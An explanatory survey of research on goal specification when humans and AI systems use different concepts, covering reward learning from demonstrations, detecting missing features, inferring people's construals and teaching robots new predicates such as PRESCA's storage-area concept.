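# Specifying goals when humans and AI systems carve the world into different concepts

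## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to have different concepts?

People tell an AI system what they want in everyday concepts such as "fragile", "polite" or "near the electronics". The system acts on its own description of the world, which may consist of pixels, a table of object positions or the activations of a neural network. Concept mismatch occurs when a concept on one side has no accurate counterpart on the other. An instruction or a piece of feedback can then lose part of its meaning when translated, so researchers in robotics, planning, interpretability and AI alignment study the problem, under several names.

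In one example, a household robot carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table with a laptop on it, and its owner wants it to keep the coffee away from electronics. The robot describes each possible motion with two numbers, the length of the path and the tilt of the cup. Neither depends on where the laptop is. The robotics literature has similar examples. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024), a robot carrying a coffee mug must consider efficiency, the mug's orientation and its distance from the user's possessions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns to hold the cup upright but still passes too near a laptop.

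### Terms and notation

A concept is a way a person or system groups situations or objects in order to think, predict or judge. For example, "electronics" groups a laptop with a phone and a power drill, but not with a bowl. Definitions vary. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) counts equivalence classes, evaluations and skills as concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. The paper tests for a concept by checking whether it helps another agent solve the task.

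A state representation is the set of variables or numbers a system uses to describe its situation. A feature is a measurable property of a state or a course of action that a reward can depend on. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) contains a typical feature for the laptop, which equals 0.3 minus the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop, or zero if the result is negative. The feature is 0.3 when the hand is directly above the laptop, 0.1 at a distance of 20 centimetres, and zero at 30 centimetres or more.

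A reward function is the rule that scores states or behaviour, and the system tries to maximise the score. In robotics papers, it is often a weighted sum of features, so a goal is a list of weights. For example, a large negative weight on the laptop feature keeps the cup away from the laptop. An ontology is the set of entities, properties and relations in an agent's model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that an agent's goal may refer to entities in its ontology, which causes problems if the ontology later changes.

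Bobu and colleagues supply a notation that keeps the two sides apart. The person takes in the scene through the senses and condenses it into a representation φ_H, which holds the aspects that matter for the task. The robot condenses its sensor readings into φ_R. The person's reward function takes φ_H as its input, while any reward function that the robot learns can only take φ_R. For a motion ξ (a trajectory) in the coffee example:

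φ_H(ξ) = (path length, cup tilt, nearness to electronics)

φ_R(ξ) = (path length, cup tilt)

Suppose two trajectories have the same length and the same tilt, but one passes over the laptop and the other over bare table. φ_R gives both the same pair of numbers. Every reward function on φ_R must therefore score them equally, so none can express the owner's preference. Bobu and colleagues also propose a measure of how well φ_R matches φ_H, based on how closely a linear map can recover one from the other.

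A robot can lack a concept even when it has the information behind it. If the robot works directly from camera images, the pixels include the laptop, and in principle the robot's representation φ_R contains everything needed to work out the human's representation φ_H. But Bobu and colleagues argue that, in practice, the robot would need an enormous and varied set of human examples to extract the right distinction from such a large space. A short list of features avoids the need for so many examples, but its designer has to foresee everything a user might care about.

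### How a system learns a reward from people

In reward learning, a system infers the reward function from what people do, most often from demonstrations (the owner guides the robot's arm through the task) or comparisons (the owner watches two motions and picks the better one). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options. The set contains the two trajectories shown in a comparison, or every trajectory the person could have produced in a demonstration. Researchers usually model the person as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of choosing a behaviour ξ rises exponentially with its reward r(ξ): P(ξ) ∝ exp(β · r(ξ)). Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches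 1. With β = 1 and two trajectories whose rewards differ by 2, the person picks the better one about 88% of the time. The system then applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of reward functions under which the observed choices were likely and lowering that of the rest.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to alternatives such as random-utility models, in which people maximise a reward that fluctuates from one choice to the next. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

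Neither objection addresses the most important assumption here, which is that the person's choices depend on a reward over φ_R. The robot interprets them that way, but they depend on a reward over φ_H. Suppose the owner compares the two coffee trajectories twenty times and always picks the one that passes over bare table. Since φ_R is the same for both, the robot's model assigns each pick a probability of one half under every candidate reward function, so the twenty answers don't change the robot's beliefs.

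### Forms of mismatch

In the clearest case, one party lacks a concept that the other has, which also happens between people. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) gives the example of a young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, then believes the tall glass holds more. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume, so the two may struggle to agree on a fair division of juice even if both want one.

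A system can also track features that play no part in the person's judgement. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot that carries coffee through a scene with a laptop, a person, an apple and other objects. The distance to the apple is irrelevant to the task. But the robot starts from only ten demonstrations, and if these happen to avoid the apple, it may learn to treat that distance as relevant. It will then behave well in scenes like the demonstrations but oddly in others.

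A robot's description of a scene can include the right objects at the wrong level of abstraction. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who prefers to avoid electronics and a robot whose description lists objects by name, including "laptop" and "drill". The names are accurate, but nothing in the description groups the two objects as electronics. A robot that learned from it to avoid the laptop would have no reason to avoid the drill. If the description is instead too coarse, with nearness to any object as its only feature, the robot can keep away from the laptop only by keeping equally far from a bowl.

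A difference is harder to notice when a person and an AI system use the same name for a concept but draw its boundary in different places. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The classifier and a person would agree on ordinary pictures of wolves, and only a wolf on grass or a husky in snow would expose the difference. Vague everyday terms leave even more room for such differences. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, give the example of a request to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The person has bold shapes and little text in mind, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both results fit the request. Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would reveal some difference even in the concepts that people and machines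 seem to share, though they take this as a premise and do not measure it.

Finally, the system may have a concept that people lack. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players, and it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move was motivated by some general pattern on the board that people had not thought of. The evidence from chess is firmer. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and kept only those with content absent from a comparison set of human games. In one of their positions, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the kingside with a rook, whereas AlphaZero moves its queen back to begin regrouping on the queenside. Four leading grandmasters got better at finding such moves after studying examples, so they were able to learn concepts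 that were new to them.

When an AI system uses a concept that a person lacks, the concepts they share can also appear to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. The navigator expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A model that locates objects accurately may also use depth below the surface, and greater depth shortens both distances. Without the concept of depth, the navigator can't make sense of how the model uses the two distances.

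### Where the problem came to light

The oldest version of this question concerns the meaning of symbols. In 1990 the psychologist Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning that does not depend on a human reader. A purely symbolic program manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on their shape. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the characters, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but someone learning Chinese as a first language would have no known meanings to start from. Harnad thought the purely symbolic model of the mind had this second problem.

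Harnad's proposed solution was to tie elementary symbols to detectors, some innate and most learned, that pick out the members of a category from sensory input. More complex symbols could then combine the elementary ones. Neural networks were the natural candidate for learning the detectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that Harnad's argument applied only to symbolic AI, unlike the philosopher John Searle's earlier Chinese Room argument, which was also aimed at neural networks. The link between a symbol and the states it is true of is now called grounding, and a trained classifier often provides it. Grounding does not by itself remove concept mismatch, because a label can be causally linked to the wrong feature of the world, as the wolf classifier's label is to snow.

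Planning researchers took up the problem once systems that learned their own representations began to outperform systems with human-designed ones. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) saw little reason to expect a system's own abstractions to match human ones. They argued that, whatever a system uses internally, it should give users an interface made of human concepts, with a classifier to recognise each one. They also warned that the list of concepts would usually be incomplete and the classifiers noisy. In robotics, Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and judged it unreasonable to assume that human and robot representations will align on their own. AI alignment theorists had raised the problem earlier, for example in de Blanc's work on agents that replace their model of the world.

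### Different concepts, different aims and factual errors

A robot that carries coffee over a laptop may have no feature for electronics in φ_R, which is concept mismatch. It may instead have the feature but give it no weight, in which case the owner and the robot describe the scene the same way but rank the outcomes differently. Or it may have the feature and the right weight but mistake the closed laptop for a book, which is an error of fact. The first problem requires a new feature, the second requires new weights, and the third requires a better camera. The coffee takes the same path in all three cases, so the robot's behaviour alone does not show which fix is needed.

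Subramonyam and colleagues define conceptual misalignment broadly enough to include differences in aims and in how much importance each side gives a consideration. Two designers who disagree about whether readability matters more than novelty would therefore be conceptually misaligned, even if they mean the same thing by both words. This definition suits their purpose of repairing misunderstandings in conversation, where differences in concepts, aims and priorities occur together. For specifying a goal, a narrower definition that excludes aims and priorities is more useful, because adjusting priorities cannot make up for a missing feature.

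Demonstrations can also be ambiguous because the person wasn't paying attention to a feature. In Merker and colleagues' paper on the coffee and the laptop, the robot does have a feature for distance to the laptop, and the demonstrations vary widely in that distance. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. To separate these cases, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. When that β is near zero, every value of the feature's weight fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot has to ask.

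The same confusion arises when the person is the one who lacks a concept. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian who waits in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who overlooks this might infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. In another example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise the building is open, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows concludes that she likes the restaurant better. Alice lacks a fact rather than a concept, but the paper models both people as planning with a simplified picture of how the world works.

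## What does a system learn wrongly when it assumes shared concepts?

A robot learns nothing from a person's choice between two motions that look the same to it. The result is worse when the person chooses based on a feature the robot doesn't represent and the motions also differ in a feature it does represent. The robot then attributes the choice to the feature it represents, and the reward function it infers gives that feature the wrong weight.

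### A worked example

Suppose the robot can carry the coffee along two paths. The direct path has length 10 and passes near the laptop, while the detour has length 14 and avoids it. The owner's true reward is minus the length of the path, minus another 10 if the path passes near the laptop. The direct path scores −20 and the detour −14, so the owner demonstrates the detour.

A robot that knows only about length can represent the reward as −w · length, where a positive w means that the owner prefers short paths. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the probability of the owner's choice is:

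P(detour) = exp(−14w) / (exp(−14w) + exp(−10w)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4w))

At the true value, w = 1, this probability is 0.018. It rises to 0.5 at w = 0 (the owner doesn't care about length) and to 0.982 at w = −1 (the owner likes long paths). If the robot starts by treating these three values as equally likely, one demonstration raises its belief in w = −1 to 65%, and five raise it to 97%. By then its belief in the true value has fallen to about one in 500 million. More demonstrations of the same kind make the robot more confident in the error. If the designer rules out negative weights, the best remaining explanation is w = 0.

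Now give the robot a second feature, nearness to the laptop, with a penalty v:

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(4w − v))

At w = 1 and v = 10, the probability of the detour is about 0.998, so the true reward now explains the owner's behaviour well. The table shows which path each robot would take in the original room and in two new ones, and how much of the owner's true reward that path would lose.

| What the robot has learned | Original room: 10 past the laptop, or 14 clear | No laptop: 10 or 14 | Laptop moved: 10 clear, or 14 past the laptop |
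|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, w = −1 | 14, loses nothing | 14, loses 4 | 14, loses 14 |
| Length only, w = 0 | Either, loses 3 on average | Either, loses 2 on average | Either, loses 7 on average |
| Length and laptop, w = 1, v = 10 | 14, loses nothing | 10, loses nothing | 10, loses nothing |

The robot with w = −1 behaves perfectly in the room where it learned, but in the last room it carries the coffee past the laptop, even though the coffee was kept away from the laptop in every demonstration.

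A robot that has the right feature can represent the right weights but can still learn the wrong ones. The demonstrations depend only on the difference v − 4w, so w = 0 and v = 6 fit them exactly as well as the true weights. A robot with those weights would take a detour of any length to avoid the laptop, whereas the owner would accept the direct path if the only detour had length 25. A few demonstrations in a room without a laptop would correct this error, because there the owner takes the short path. They would not help the robot that knows only about length. After five detours in one room and five direct paths in the other, its best estimate is w = 0, as if the owner had been choosing at random.

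### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the danger. In their model, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, scaled so that the vector of weights has length 1. The learner sees only some of the features, or some linear combinations of them. The "teaching risk" is the length of the part of the weight vector that is invisible to the learner. It is 0 if the learner can see everything that affects the reward and 1 if it can see nothing that does. In the coffee example the true weights are −1 and −10, and the robot can't see the second, so the teaching risk is 10/√101, or about 0.995. (The figure depends on the units in which one measures length.)

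A learner that copies the teacher perfectly in every respect it can see may still lose some of the true reward. Haug and colleagues prove that this loss is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies (rules for choosing actions). The learner is therefore guaranteed to behave well if the teaching risk is low, but it could behave very badly if the risk is high.

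Their smallest example has five cells in a row, with rewards that rise from left to right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert teacher goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner sees only that the teacher leaves the middle and doesn't return, so it may just as well go to the left-hand end, where the rewards are lowest. The teacher can reduce this loss by giving a demonstration that earns less reward, moving back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. The learner's only other way to match this is to use the left-hand neighbour instead, which loses much less reward than going to the far end.

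Haug and colleagues also show that, under a technical smoothness assumption, when the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best behaviour is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. A person who acts perfectly will therefore seem to the learner to make mistakes, which the learner can use as a warning that it lacks a feature.

### Detecting that no reward fits

If the original room had a third path, of length 20 and clear of the laptop, the owner would still take the path of length 14. A robot that knows only about length cannot explain this choice, because a preference for short paths would favor the first path and a preference for long paths would favor the third. No value of w gives the owner's choice a probability above 0.34, barely higher than the one-in-three chance of a random pick. With the laptop feature and the true weights, the probability is 0.995.

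Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a detection method on this observation. Earlier methods tracked which reward was most likely to be correct, but assumed that one of them was. In the new method, the robot instead uses the person's input to estimate β, the reliability of the person's choices. The estimate is high when some reward over the known features explains the input and low when none does, in which case the robot should learn little from the input. In the room with three paths, a robot that fixes the size of w at 1 has a best estimate of β of only 0.04.

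The 2018 paper deals with physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot's arm while it carries a cup. In one example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table. The new method compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

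β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose a person pushes with strength 5. If a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, almost none of the effort was wasted, and the person probably meant to change those features. If a push of 3 would have been enough, β is about sixteen times lower, and the person probably meant to change something else. The robot uses a set of pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that the push concerned a known feature. The lower that probability, the less the robot learns from the push.

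Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm that either carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that participants were correcting. In those tasks, the new method came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push, and in the other tasks the two performed equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person meant.

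*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot spread its belief over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or discard the input.

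Two further tests showed the method's limits. In one, the robot's start and end points stayed the same but the person was in a different position, so some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of those demonstrations, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The same thing happens in the room with two paths, where w = −1 explains the detour almost perfectly and nothing seems wrong. In the other test, people kept the cup close to the table, a feature the robot already had. The optimal motion lowers the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. The robot identified the right feature only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

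A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy or that the Boltzmann model describes people badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a bad model of the person. A high β doesn't rule out a mismatch either. The more rewards a system can represent, the more likely a wrong one will fit, so richer models need more varied input before a mismatch shows. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues still listed detecting mismatches quickly during an interaction as an open problem. People may also neglect a feature while demonstrating, even though the robot has it. Merker and colleagues look for this neglect in features whose values vary widely between demonstrations.

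Later work tries to get less ambiguous input from people. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only that object can explain the correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system for spoken corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction, and proposes a new one if they don't. The system doesn't have to infer a missing feature from odd-looking movements, but the person has to put the objection into words.

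### When the person has the simpler picture

The same error occurs in the other direction, when the person leaves out something that the system knows about. Rane and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who didn't know that she could reach the bakery. They also mention people who don't apply for federal financial support because they don't know they are eligible. An observer who overlooks this would conclude that these people don't want the money.

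To model such cases, Rane and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, the standard name for inferring a reward function from behaviour. The usual version assumes that the person plans with the true dynamics T, which give the probability that each action leads to each state. It looks for the reward R that best explains a trajectory ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) · P(R)

Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the dynamics, which they call a construal. The observer has to infer the reward and the construal together:

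P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They also give an upper limit on how much the two methods' policies can differ in true reward. The limit is γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃ for any state and action. R_max is the largest reward available in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1, but it is of little use in cases like Alice's. If she is certain that an open door is locked, the difference between T and T̃ is 2, and with γ = 0.9 the limit is 180 · R_max. No two policies can differ by more than 20 · R_max there, so the limit does not rule out a large error or show that one occurs.

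Rane and colleagues simulated people moving through small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had notches, lighter squares that a person could walk through. In the hardest scenario, the simulated person preferred the pink goal but treated every block as solid, and so could reach pink in only one of three mazes and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method, which assumes the person knows about the notches, inferred with confidence that the person preferred yellow. The joint method, which infers the person's concepts and preferences together, correctly inferred a preference for pink, because someone who preferred yellow would have gone there every time, and someone who preferred pink and knew about the notches would never have gone to yellow.

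The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. At least 98% judged the preference correctly in the three easier scenarios, and 70% did in the hardest. Their answers correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. So the study shows that most people can allow for a gap in someone else's knowledge when they know it may exist, but not that they would suspect one unprompted.

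In a 2024 position paper, Rane and colleagues conclude that aligning concepts is a prerequisite for aligning values. They compare the problem to a conversation between an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, who mean such different things by "motion" that they would struggle to agree on goals for their science. The maze results support a weaker claim, that the observer needs an accurate model of the person's concepts but doesn't need to share them, because the joint method infers what the walker wants even though the walker still doesn't know about the notches.

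The method also requires the observer to have at least the concepts the person has. Rane and colleagues wrote both possible construals into the program by hand, one with notches and one without, and they acknowledge that this would not be enough in the real world. An observer that knows about notches can work out how someone would act without considering them, but a robot that has no concept of a laptop can't consider the hypothesis that its owner is avoiding one.

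### When the user is wrong about the system

A user who shares all the relevant concepts with the system can still specify a goal badly if they are wrong about what the system's actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, illustrate this with a three-state problem. An agent starts in one state and can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe outcome but has confused the two switches, so any reward function that seems right to the supervisor will favour the switch that leads to the unsafe state.

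Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that there may be no single "true" reward function that produces the desired outcome both in the user's model of the world and in the real one. The proof relies on the agent being able to earn reward only by pressing a switch. This is because rewards depend on the current state and the action taken there, and the agent takes no actions in the end states. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. The example also shows the advantage of stating a goal in terms of outcomes, provided that the system can recognise them.

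Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the reward function as evidence of what the user expects to happen. An expectation limits how often the agent visits certain states, for example "never enter this state". Their algorithm infers which behaviour the user had in mind from the reward function and a model of the user's beliefs, which they assume is available. The user may want the agent to avoid any state that this behaviour never enters, and to reach any state that every version of it passes through. The algorithm then searches for a policy that meets all these possible requirements in the real world. If there isn't one, it queries the user about the states that cause the conflict ("do I need to avoid this state?") and tries again.

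They tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 cells. In one kind, the robot could use a moving walkway that the user didn't know about. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid, and took less than five minutes even on the largest. By design, the policies it returns never violate an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but that method can't ask questions. In these tests, a program answered the algorithm's questions correctly, whereas real users might misunderstand a question or answer it wrongly.

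Questions of this kind can correct a false belief, but they can't supply a missing concept. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user and the robot describe the world with the same set of states, or at least that each of the robot's states corresponds to exactly one of the user's, which allows the user's description to be coarser than the robot's. In the coffee example, however, the robot's description is too coarse, because "a path of length 10" covers both a path past the laptop and a path across bare table. The robot could ask whether it needs to avoid paths of length 10, but the owner would have to answer yes in the original room and no in a room without a laptop.

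## How can a user state a goal that the system's state description has no term for?

If a robot describes paths only by their length, its owner cannot state a goal that mentions a laptop. The owner needs a way to add a term to the robot's vocabulary, and the robot needs a way to detect when that term applies. Better inference from the owner's behaviour does not solve this problem.

### Goals as formulas

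Planning software normally takes a goal as a logical formula over predicates. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as inside(X, Y), with a test that returns true or false for given objects in any state. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use the term "ground atom" for a predicate with its objects filled in. For example, Holding(spot, apple) is true when the robot Spot is holding the apple. A goal is a list of ground atoms that must all be true at the end of the plan. In an example from *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the predicates are on(X, Y), inside(X, Y), holding(X) and open(X), and the instruction "Put the cup in the cabinet" becomes the goal inside(cup, cabinet).

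The planner also needs a description of each action. Placing the cup in the cabinet might have the preconditions holding(cup) and open(cabinet), and the effect inside(cup, cabinet). The planner checks which atoms are true now and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Traditionally, people write the action descriptions by hand. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), for example, a human expert defines the predicates, preconditions and effects.

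With the right predicates, the coffee owner's wish is easy to write. In every state of the plan, and for every object x:

electronics(x) → ¬above(cup, x)

If the designer supplied above(X, Y), the owner can write ¬above(cup, laptop) even without the predicate electronics(x). But this doesn't cover the power drill or anything else the owner forgets to list. If every ground atom has the same truth value in two states, no goal can distinguish them, just as no reward function on φ_R can distinguish two trajectories with the same φ_R.

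When the state is an image or a learned vector, it may contain no predicates. An image of 56 by 56 pixels has 9,408 colour values, and no single value determines whether a cup is above a laptop. To write the goal directly, the user would have to specify which combinations of values satisfy it. A learned vector may be shorter, but nobody chose what its numbers mean. In both cases, applying the user's word requires a classifier that maps the state to true or false.

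### The case for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this interface of human concepts in 2021 and argued for it by rejecting two alternatives. The first was for people to learn to read the system's internal representation, which the group called a poor way to design our own future. The second was for people and the system to exchange raw data, such as images, video clips and motion trajectories. A person can in theory convey any preference by comparing clips, but the group thought the mental effort would be intolerable in complex tasks, especially for a preference that can be stated in one sentence.

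The strongest objection is that an interface gives the user and the system a shared word, but the system acts on the classifier behind that word. If the classifier is wrong in some states, a system that maximises reward can end up in exactly those states while the user believes the goal was clear. Kambhampati and colleagues warn about noisy classifiers and also describe a subtler failure, in which the system interprets a demonstration using only the concepts it already has and doesn't detect that one is missing. They suggest that the system keep some uncertainty about every interpretation and go back to the user when its concepts don't match the user's.

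Some goals are also hard to express in symbols. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, give the example of a simulated humanoid whose standard reward combines explicit quantities such as speed and control force. It learns to run at the right speed but moves unnaturally, and few people could write a formula for a natural gait. This limits the proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because they never claimed that symbols should be the only channel. The objection about classifiers is harder to answer in general, because it depends on how accurately a system can learn a user's concept and how much work the user has to do.

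### Teaching a missing predicate

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built PRESCA, a system that learns a missing concept from the user. They tested it in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent must bring a ladder to a target. The agent can either collect planks and craft a ladder, or enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system lacks the concept in_storage_area.

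To train a classifier for a new concept such as in_storage_area, PRESCA asks the user how the concept relates to one the system already has a term for. The agent can only pick up the broken ladder from inside the storage area, so there is a causal link from in_storage_area to has_broken_ladder. If has_broken_ladder is false in one state and true in the next, in_storage_area must have been true in the first. Asking the user to label random states would be slow for a rare concept. If in_storage_area were true in 5% of states, the user would have to label about 2,000 states to provide 100 positive examples.

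PRESCA lets the agent act at random until such a change occurs, then saves the state just before it as a "seed" example. It collects 40 seeds for the target concept. It doesn't need to ask the user about these seeds if the known concept is accurate and has only one possible cause. But an agent can have a ladder because it repaired a broken one or because it had planks, so if the known concept is has_ladder, PRESCA has to ask which cause was present.

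PRESCA then expands the set of examples using two assumptions. The locality assumption is that a concept usually stays true for a few steps, so states on a short random walk from a seed are probably positive too. The rarity assumption is that a concept is false in most states, so a randomly chosen state is probably negative. The user labels states sampled in both ways until the system has 100 positive and 200 negative examples, which it uses to train a neural network classifier.

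If the known concept is several links away, PRESCA has to learn the concepts in between, but only well enough to find seeds for the next one. To ask the user fewer questions, it has them draw a box around the part of an image that shows the concept, for 15 images per concept. A second network compresses image patches so the system can compare them. The system then automatically labels the 5% of images that best match each box as positive and the 75% that match worst as negative. These labels contain errors, so PRESCA doesn't use them for the target concept. It also tracks how often a classifier trained on them leads to a real seed, and asks for more labels if the success rate is low.

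Finally, the system subtracts 2 from the agent's reward at each step when the classifier detects that the agent is in the storage area. The original reward was 1 for delivering the ladder, minus a small penalty per step. The researchers added 2 for picking up the broken ladder, so that an ordinary agent would always violate the user's preference. Ignoring the step penalty and discounting, the storage route earned 3 and the plank route earned 1 before the subtraction. The storage route includes at least two steps in the storage area (arriving and picking up the ladder), so it now earns at most −1.

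On all ten maps, the PRESCA agent delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area. The baseline agent, trained on the original reward, also delivered the ladder every time but never followed the preference to avoid the storage area. The table shows how much work the user had to do.

| Concept known at the start | Links to in_storage_area | Questions with PRESCA | Boxes drawn | Questions without the box method |
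|---|---|---|---|---|
| has_broken_ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | Not applicable |
| has_ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| ladder_at_docker | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

The final classifier's 100 positive and 200 negative examples account for nearly all of the 303 questions, so PRESCA's choices of states to show were almost always right. The box method saved 146 questions with two links and 307 with three. However, Soni and colleagues did not test random questioning or learning from comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure PRESCA's advantage over either. We can learn little from the baseline's complete failure, because the researchers designed the reward to produce it and never told that agent about the preference.

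The user was also a program that answered every question correctly and drew every box around the agent. A real person who mislabelled 5% of the states would introduce about 15 errors into 303 answers. They might get tired, or change their mind about whether the doorway belongs to the storage area. They might also give the wrong causal link, so the system would search for seeds in the wrong places. The experiment shows that PRESCA can learn a sharply defined concept already contained in the program, but not that it can learn a vaguely defined one from a person.

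Classifier errors in either direction could cause problems. If the classifier missed the states where the agent picks up the broken ladder, the storage route would become attractive again. If it wrongly flagged a state on the only path to the target, the penalty would be twice the reward for delivering the ladder.

The search for seeds would also be awkward on a real robot. The coffee owner could explain that coffee only lands on a laptop if the cup was above it, but the robot would have to spill coffee on laptops to collect examples. To avoid that, it would need a simulator or recordings of past accidents. The work does become more useful over time, because PRESCA keeps each new concept for later users.

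### Preferences of degree

A yes-or-no predicate can express "stay out of the storage area", but "walk more softly" is a matter of degree. The owner of a household robot may want it to take softer, smaller steps at night but be unable to say exactly how soft they should be. Guan and colleagues let the user ask for more or less of an attribute such as softness or step size.

In the first of their two methods, the developers rank short clips of behaviour by each attribute. A network learns a score f(s, α) for how strongly each state s shows attribute α, and the strength F of the attribute in a clip is the sum of these scores. The probability that clip 1 shows more of the attribute than clip 2 is:

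P(clip 1 ≻ clip 2 | α) = exp(F₁) / (exp(F₁) + exp(F₂))

This is the Boltzmann formula with attribute strength in place of reward. A second network then learns a reward function that takes a target strength for every attribute, such as −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, and gives higher rewards to behaviour closer to the target. Training this network requires no more human labels, because the first network can measure how far each clip is from the target.

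The robot shows a motion, the user replies "softer" or "smaller steps", and the system adjusts a numerical target by binary search without showing the user the numbers. Three answers about one attribute can narrow the range of possible targets to an eighth of its original size, about the precision Guan and colleagues required in their tests.

Their other method learns to edit a motion directly, without the scores. Given a clip, an attribute and a direction, it rewards the smallest noticeable change that leaves the other attributes alone. This makes it easier to add attributes, but the developers must find pairs of clips that differ by just the right amount, and the user reaches the desired behaviour more slowly.

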